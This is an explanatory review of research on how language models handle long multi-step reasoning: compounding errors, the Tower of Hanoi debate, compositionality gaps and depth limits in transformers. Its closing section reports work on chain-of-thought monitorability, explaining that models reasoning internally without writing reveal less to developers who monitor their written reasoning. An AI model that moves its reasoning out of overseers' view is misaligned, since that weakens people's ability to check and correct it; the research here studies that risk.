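*Faith and Fate* also argues mathematically that models of this kind will fail on long problems. If each step is right with probability p and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of a correct result after n steps is pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a model would solve a 100-step problem about 37% of the time and a 500-step problem less than 1% of the time.

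The calculation assumes that the error rate stays the same, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. Dziri and colleagues relax the last assumption in one of their proofs. Let e be the chance of a new mistake at each step, and c the chance that a step takes the model from a wrong result back to a right one. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

sₙ = (1 − e) × sₙ₋₁ + c × (1 − sₙ₋₁)

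As n grows, sₙ approaches c/(c + e). Dziri and colleagues assume that a model recovers from an error only by luck, which makes c tiny and the limit close to zero. But a model that checks its work can have a much larger c. If e is 1% and c is 9%, the model will still be right about 90% of the time on very long problems.

Another remedy is to check each step before going on to the next. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved a puzzle of just over a million moves without a mistake. MAKER makes a separate language model call for each move and discards answers that show signs of error. It repeats the call until one answer leads by a set number of votes, k.

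Suppose that every question has only two possible answers, that the model picks the right one 99% of the time, and that its errors are independent. A vote that requires a lead of k then picks the wrong answer with probability 1/(1 + 99ᵏ). The system would complete a million moves without error about 34% of the time with a required lead of three votes, and about 99% of the time with a lead of four.

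MAKER's success shows that small errors don't have to add up. But the surrounding system splits up the task so that each call only has to do one step, which leaves open whether a model could carry out a million steps by itself.

### Adding up long lists

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how errors build up. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words, then named one word after another and asked for the running total. The task requires no planning, since the model only has to look up each number and add it.

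When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first word. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 words in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per word, 86% of the runs would have been free of errors at that point.

Part of the reason is that mistakes led to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues edited the conversations so that some of the model's earlier totals were wrong, then tested it on the hundredth word. They checked only whether it added the right number to its last total, so the earlier errors did not directly lower its score. The more wrong totals a conversation contained, the less accurate the model became, and larger models were just as vulnerable. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were not affected, even when every earlier total was wrong.

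The formula pⁿ is therefore too optimistic for a model whose mistakes breed more mistakes, and too pessimistic for one that corrects itself.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the longest list that a model could add up in a single answer at least 80% of the time. Large models that had to answer directly managed no more than six numbers. With written reasoning, the results were very different:

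| Model | Numbers added |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. When errors are this rare, a small improvement in accuracy per step greatly increases the number of steps a model can complete. Under the simple formula, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693.

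A long sum is a fairly forgiving test, though, because the model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. It can't reorder or group the moves in a puzzle where each move depends on the position left by the previous move.

### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is about puzzles of that kind. The paper, by Apple researchers, caused a public argument when it came out in June. The best-known of its four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg to help. The player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

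To move the largest of n discs, the player must first move the other n − 1 out of the way and then move them back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2ⁿ − 1. Five discs take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The remaining puzzles are checker jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap sides along a line with one gap, and Blocks World, which involves restacking blocks.

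Shojaee and colleagues compared models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, with similar models that don't. They also ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode. Each model had 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and a program checked every move.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero or close to it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 18.2% of towers with eight discs and almost none with nine. In river crossing, most models already failed at three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

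On small puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more reasoning, but they began to write less near the size at which they stopped succeeding, even though most were still far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. This decline was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini.

Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution method in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, the method is a short procedure that produces every move. For checker jumping, it is a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, so following it still takes a lot of exploration. The Hanoi result is therefore better evidence that models have trouble carrying out a procedure they are given.

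### Is the collapse really sudden?

An abrupt drop from success to failure might suggest that a model has no real method. But because each disc doubles the number of moves, even a small, constant error rate produces a steep drop. Here is the chance of solving the tower at three levels of accuracy per move, assuming that the model never corrects itself:

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
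|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors can solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles with about three more discs. The model would appear to fail abruptly beyond a certain number of discs at either error rate.

A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs but typically went wrong 40 to 50 moves into the eight-disc puzzle. It sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve discs, although it got past move 100 with ten. The early moves are no harder with twelve discs, because the first 1,023 moves of the shortest solution are the same as the whole ten-disc solution. The model seems to have worked less reliably when the whole task was longer, which fits the finding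 that it also reasoned less.

### Impossible crossings and long answers

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, came out the same month. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper's most damaging point is that some of the puzzles had no solution. There is no way to get six or more pairs across the river with a boat that holds three people, yet the models scored zero for failing to do it.

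Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases from a revised version of their paper, without quite admitting the mistake. They write that "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, where the best boat size is four. They also point out that the models had mostly failed by three pairs, which is solvable, so the error did not cause the collapse.

Lawsen's second point is that the solutions to the largest puzzles are too long for the models to write out. A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so twelve discs need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed the towers with more than twelve discs. But Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed before nine discs, where the list of moves would have fitted easily. Lawsen suggests that the models chose to stop early, and cites a rerun in which one wrote that it would stop "to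 avoid making this too long".

Some models may have cut their answers short, but that doesn't explain the failures that Shojaee and colleagues describe. With ten discs, the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves. A model that cuts its answer short should still get the early moves right.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the collapse, since language models normally choose each token partly at random. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most likely token, its accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes or slightly smaller ones. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but not accumulating errors, because a model can make mistakes without any randomness.

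Finally, Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, instead of listing the moves themselves. The models succeeded nearly every time, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data. They compare the request to a student asking to use software in an exam on solving integrals by hand.

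The program for 15 discs is the same as the one for three, so a model can write it without working through the 32,767 moves. A correct program shows that the model can state the rule, perhaps from memory, but the computer applies it. This is still evidence against one explanation of the collapse, that the models had memorised some small solutions and had no general method.

### Reruns without the impossible cases

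Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, because they often moved back and forth between legal positions without making progress.

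The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in the puzzle's structure, not in the length of the output. Their experiment does show that the output limit wasn't the cause, but errors still accumulate when an answer is split up, since one bad move in any stage spoils the solution. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the eight-disc puzzle 8% of the time, and could easily fail all ten attempts allowed. MAKER also splits up the solution, but it uses voting to catch errors along the way.

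The river-crossing result changed completely when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. Gemini succeeded with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. This is less impressive than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. Nobody is separated from their agent, and the 197 crossings repeat the same two moves. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, which has very few solutions and no such simple pattern, so the number of steps alone is evidently a poor measure of difficulty.

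*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on nine kinds of puzzle. The strongest models generally kept solving puzzles at higher levels of difficulty, but none was best at everything. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, where GPT-5 Pro collapsed. On logic formulas, only GPT-5 Pro stayed perfect up to the sixth level, and it also did well on river crossing.

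Utsho and colleagues treat sudden drops in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching because they expect a model with a real algorithm to get worse gradually. But their paper also gives the formula for how errors compound, which predicts a sharp drop even for a model that follows the right algorithm. They also count unfinished and unreadable answers as collapses, so some of the failures may again come from the length or format of the answers.

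### Checked proofs and unaided steps

By late 2026, models were writing long proofs that passed proof checkers such as Lean, which accept a proof only if every step follows from what came before. Small errors have therefore not stopped these models from producing long chains of reasoning without gaps. It is hard to maintain that today's systems solve multi-step problems mainly by matching familiar fragments.

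Writing a proof is still different from listing Hanoi moves. A model can drop an approach that isn't working, prove a result once and use it many times, and leave routine calculation to the proof checker. If it can run the checker as it goes, it also learns immediately when a step fails. The finished proof doesn't show how many mistakes the model made along the way.

Models can still be very unreliable when they do a long calculation without such help. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested this in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* with a hidden formula made of many conditions. Each condition is met if three particular bits out of twelve are all 1, and each can be switched on or off. An example is labeled 1 if an odd number of the switched-on conditions are met, and 0 otherwise.

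The model receives all the conditions found so far and 32 new examples, and has to find the next condition. For each example, it must work out which known conditions are met. It can then use the label to determine whether the new condition is also met, and look for three bits that fit all the examples. With 127 known conditions, about half of them switched on, this takes roughly 2,000 checks. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

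Koplow and colleagues gave the task to OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, both set to reason at length:

| Known conditions | Sol 5.6, no tools | Sol 5.6, running code | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

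Koplow and colleagues describe the failures without tools as a collapse of reasoning on unfamiliar problems. But the same models solved nearly every problem when they could write and run a program, so they must have been able to find a correct method. They couldn't reliably carry out the calculation themselves.

Koplow and colleagues separate the two abilities more directly. They let two smaller Qwen models solve one step with code, then left the working program in view for the next step but did not let the models run it. Both models scored below 1%, about what guessing would give, even with three chances to revise their answers. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping, likewise finds that models need to break a long task into parts to remain stable.

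People would also make a mistake somewhere in 2,000 checks by hand, and nobody would conclude that they didn't understand the rule. But a careful person can go back over the work and find the mistake. For very long problems, how often a model finds its own mistakes unaided matters more than its accuracy on a single step, and a score for the final answer doesn't measure that.

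## Chained questions and how many steps a model can do without writing

To complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and Yoko Ono was his wife. *Hopping Too Late* (2024), the source of this example, calls Lennon the bridge entity because the first fact leads to him and the second starts from him. Two-fact questions usually test what a model can do without writing down its steps, so it has to work out the bridge internally. The Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, shows how long a model can keep going when it may write its steps down.

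A model can know both facts and still get the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, measured how often this happens:

compositionality gap = combined questions missed despite knowing both facts / all combined questions with both facts known

Press and colleagues found a gap of roughly 40% for the GPT-3 models, whatever their size. At that rate, a model that could supply both facts for 60 questions would miss 24 of them when the facts had to be combined. Larger models could supply more facts, but they didn't get better at combining them.

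The gap has also turned up in models newer than GPT-3. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found it in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, on tasks such as giving the Spanish word for a word's opposite, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The paper counts failures as a share of all examples, which would give 24% instead of 40% in the case above, so gaps from different papers are not always comparable.

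*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three very small models on 20 chains, with two wordings of each combined question:

| Model | First fact | Second fact | Combined, wording 1 | Combined, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

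On the first wording, the gap is 40% for Qwen and 45% for Gemma, close to the old figure for GPT-3. But with so few questions, a score of 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The typical mistake was to stop at the bridge, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

Other tests give smaller gaps. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), which uses two-fact questions in several languages, models failed at most 18% of the time after answering both parts correctly.

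### Right answers without the bridge

A model can answer correctly without using the bridge. "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" appear together in many articles, so a model could connect them by association alone. Such answers make the gap look smaller than it is.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude shortcuts in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by removing questions that models could guess and questions whose starting point and answer might have occurred together in training text. The best models still correctly answered about 80% of the combined questions whose facts they knew when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Models can evidently combine some facts without writing, but their success varies too much between kinds of question for a single figure to describe the gap well.

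In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), the bridge is always one of 100,000 people, so it is hard to guess. One question asks for the birthday of a person's friend. For a held-out group of people, accuracy on single facts reached 97%. Yet even when a model could name the friend and give the friend's birthday, it usually failed the combined question. This is a failure of systematicity, since the facts were familiar and only the combination was new.

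### When the bridge comes too late

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes several studies that looked for the bridge in models' internal vectors. These studies found that a model often retrieves the right bridge but does not use it in its higher layers.

One explanation is that the model identifies the bridge too late to use it. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer normally acts only once before the model produces its next token. The model's facts are spread over these layers. If the layers that store facts about John Lennon's marriage come before the layer where the model identifies "John Lennon" as the bridge, the model can't do the second lookup.

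*Hopping Too Late* tests this by copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the network continue from there. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. That figure is generous, because only one of many possible copies had to work. But the copied vector came from the model's own attempt at the same question, so the model already had the necessary facts and lacked only a second pass through the layers that could use them.

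### How far information travels in three layers

A step that depends on an earlier result must happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can take before it answers. The limit is not simply one step per layer, because all positions in the text can combine information at the same time.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, worked out how far this can go. Their problems are chains of numbers. Given the facts 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4, and the starting number 1, three steps lead to 4. They assume that the first layer joins the two numbers in each fact. In every later layer, each position collects everything held by earlier positions with which it shares a number. Here is what the positions hold:

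| | Fact 1→2 | Fact 2→3 | Fact 3→4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| After layer 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

After two layers, the question has moved only one step, from 1 to 2, but the position of the third fact has joined two facts into the piece 2, 3, 4. In layer 3, that piece moves the question two steps, from 2 to 4. In a longer chain, the pieces would then cover four facts, so a fourth layer would take the question from three steps to seven. Each extra layer doubles the reach and adds one step, so L layers give 2^(L−1) − 1 steps.

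Some orders of the facts allow more steps. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so if 3→4 comes after both 2→3 and 4→5, its position can collect both neighbours in layer 2 and hold 2, 3, 4, 5. The question then reaches 5 in layer 3, completing four steps. Tian and colleagues prove that under their rules the best order allows (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps with L layers. Depending on the order, the maximum is 3 to 4 steps with three layers, 7 to 13 with four and 15 to 40 with five.

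They then trained three-layer transformers and tested them on facts that had not appeared in training. Accuracy was perfect on three-step chains, 46.1% on four-step chains and 25.1% on five-step chains. Accuracy on four-step chains was about 90% when the third fact came after both the second and fourth, and about 20% otherwise.

The split by order is better evidence than the overall drop, which could just mean that longer chains are harder to learn. The split compares chains with the same number of steps, and the theory predicts which of them will succeed. The accuracies for the two groups are also consistent with the overall accuracy. If the facts are in random order, the third comes after both the second and the fourth a third of the time, so the expected overall accuracy is about 43% (90% × 1/3 + 20% × 2/3), close to the measured 46.1%.

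The formula also shows why a shortage of layers is a poor explanation for failures on two-fact questions, since even 20 layers would allow more than half a million steps under these rules. But all the facts in these chains are in the prompt, where every layer can access them. A model asked about John Lennon's wife has to find the fact in its weights, and the computation may already have passed the layer that stores it.

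### What a fixed number of layers rules out

*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys circuit theory, which gives a more general limit. A circuit passes bits through layers of simple gates. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the input's length, and some gates may take a majority vote over any number of bits.

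Theorists have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers without writing intermediate steps. To show that a particular task is impossible for such a model, one also has to show that the task lies outside TC0, which nobody has done for the most interesting tasks.

One example is tracking five cups as someone repeatedly rearranges them. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) explains that most theorists believe this task and evaluating nested true-or-false formulas both lie outside TC0. If they are right, no fixed stack of layers can track the cups through ever longer sequences of rearrangements.

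The theorem applies to problems that grow without limit, so it doesn't determine whether a particular model can follow 20 rearrangements, or 200. A large enough network could in principle store a table of answers for every sequence up to some length. The theorem also covers fewer tasks than people sometimes suppose. Yuan and colleagues list multi-digit addition among the things that fixed-depth transformers can't do, but addition is well inside TC0, and so is multiplication. The theorem therefore can't explain why GPT-3 failed to multiply longer numbers.

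A chain of thought removes the limit because the model runs through its layers again for every token it writes. A model that writes the order of the cups after every move only has to apply one rearrangement at a time. Yuan and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer with T written steps can simulate any circuit with T gates, in effect by computing one gate per step. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can in theory compute anything a computer can.

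That result concerns what some setting of the network's weights could do, and training may never find that setting. Kraus and colleagues studied when a model trained on short written solutions will apply the method to longer ones. They prove that an idealised learner with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings can't be expected to do this for problems outside TC0, so for such a learner, written steps are not a reliable way past that limit.

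The obstacles are copying long strings and finding the most recent value of something that has changed several times. Kraus and colleagues get around both by giving each memory cell its own label and having the model record changes instead of values. If a cell started at 0 and the log contains two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, the cell now holds 1, whatever the order of the entries. With an unlimited supply of labels, a model can provably learn to carry out any computation in this format. In their experiments, ordinary written steps did not carry over to longer problems, but labels and recorded changes helped.

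Long written solutions also accumulate errors, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that unaided accuracy at tracking a changing state falls to 50% at a depth between 19 and 31.

### Two skills from examples in the prompt

Failures can also occur on tasks that need very little depth. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested 12 open models on nine tasks that each combine two simple skills. The prompt teaches the skills through examples. In one task, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the words":

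- "* Dry Lie" gives "Wet Stand"
- "Sad Less #" gives "Less Sad"
- "* Eager Proud #" gives "Humble Listless"

The model then gets a new pair of words with both signs. Each prompt contains 2 to 30 examples of each separate skill and up to 10 of the combination, in random order.

The models usually did worse when the prompt contained more examples of the separate skills, though more examples of the combination helped. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples per skill rose from 2 to 30. The models often applied only one of the skills, and did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of that skill. They seem to have matched the new item to whichever kind of example was most common.

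The models relied largely on the sign that marked each task. When Liu and colleagues gave the combined task a different sign from the separate skills, extra examples of those skills had little effect. Adding intermediate steps to the combined examples didn't reliably help either, because the models could still apply a skill at the wrong step. Marking which step each single-skill example illustrated did improve accuracy.

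A limit on the number of steps is unlikely to explain these results, because the same models did better with more examples of the combined task, which takes just as many steps. The models had trouble recognising that the task had two parts. However, most of the models tested are from 2023, and one of the newer ones, a small DeepSeek model, was less affected, partly because it had already reached its best accuracy on the easier tasks.

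### Lookups in health records

Real questions aren't labeled with the number of steps they require. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, Basu (2026) sorted 301 questions that clinicians had asked about patients' records by their number of steps. A one-step question might ask for the patient's allergies. A three-step question might ask whether the patient qualifies for extra breast cancer screening, which requires combining facts from the record with a guideline. A language model assigned the number of steps before the tests began, and the majority view of three doctors matched the model's label on 47 of 50 questions.

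| Steps | Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same, with extended thinking | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 30.6% | 34.2% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 46 | 28.3% | 30.4% | 26.1% | 28.3% |
| 3 | 42 | 21.4% | 19.0% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| 4 or more | 102 | 17.6% | 19.6% | 14.7% | 23.5% |

Accuracy falls in every column as the number of steps increases, but the models already fail about two thirds of the one-step questions. Basu did not test whether the models could do each lookup in a longer question separately, so the study doesn't measure a compositionality gap. If each step had been an independent lookup with a 30.6% chance of success, Claude would have answered fewer than 1% of the four-step questions. The levels clearly differ in more than the number of steps. Many of the questions in the last row ask for a summary of several parts of the record, which gives the model more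 to leave out. Omissions accounted for 72.5% of Claude's answers in that row, compared with 52.3% for one-step questions.

Basu cut the records to 8,000 characters, which could have removed information needed to answer the questions. Claude did no better with 32,000 characters, so the cuts probably didn't cause the decline. Its scores at that length were 30.6%, 19.6%, 14.3% and 14.7%, from the first row to the last.

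The evidence that extended thinking doesn't help with longer chains is weaker. Claude could use up to 3,000 thinking tokens but averaged only 70 on one-step questions and 136 on the hardest ones, which is a few sentences. Raising the limit to 16,000 hardly changed how much it wrote, so these experiments don't show what long written reasoning would have achieved. Two models designed to reason at length, o4-mini and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, also did worse as the number of steps rose, which is better evidence that writing doesn't remove the difficulty.

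Basu presents the results as consistent with theorems about transformers, but acknowledges that the link is only qualitative. Peng and colleagues proved one of these theorems, which shows that an attention layer can't reliably combine two lookups over n items if H(d + 1)p is less than n log n. H is the number of attention heads, d the size of the vectors and p the number of bits per value. The left side is roughly how much information the layer can pass on, and the right side is how much is needed to write out a complete lookup table. The theorem applies to a single layer, but the models in the study have many layers.

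### Better pretraining, more steps without writing

Within these limits, models are getting better at reasoning without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves with better pretraining, as measured by lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. OpenAI studied this because developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, which reveals less if models can do more of their reasoning internally.

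This is consistent with the theorems, which set an upper limit for a given number of layers. Training determines how close a model gets to that limit. A model with dozens of layers that fails a two-fact question is using far less depth than it has, so better training can help a great deal and still leave the model far below the limit. The finding is evidence against treating GPT-3's 40% as a fixed property of language models, but it doesn't establish what causes the improvement, because models with lower perplexity may also be larger or have more layers.

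OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve a model's reasoning without writing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the text through the same layers several times before producing a token. Thirty layers used four times allow as many dependent steps as 120 layers used once. The TC0 limit still applies if the number of loops is fixed, but not if the number can grow with the length of the problem.

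Looping could be especially useful for two-fact questions. If the model arrives at "John Lennon" too late in the first round to look up his wife, the second round takes the name back through the layers that hold that fact. The transplants in *Hopping Too Late* did much the same thing by hand.
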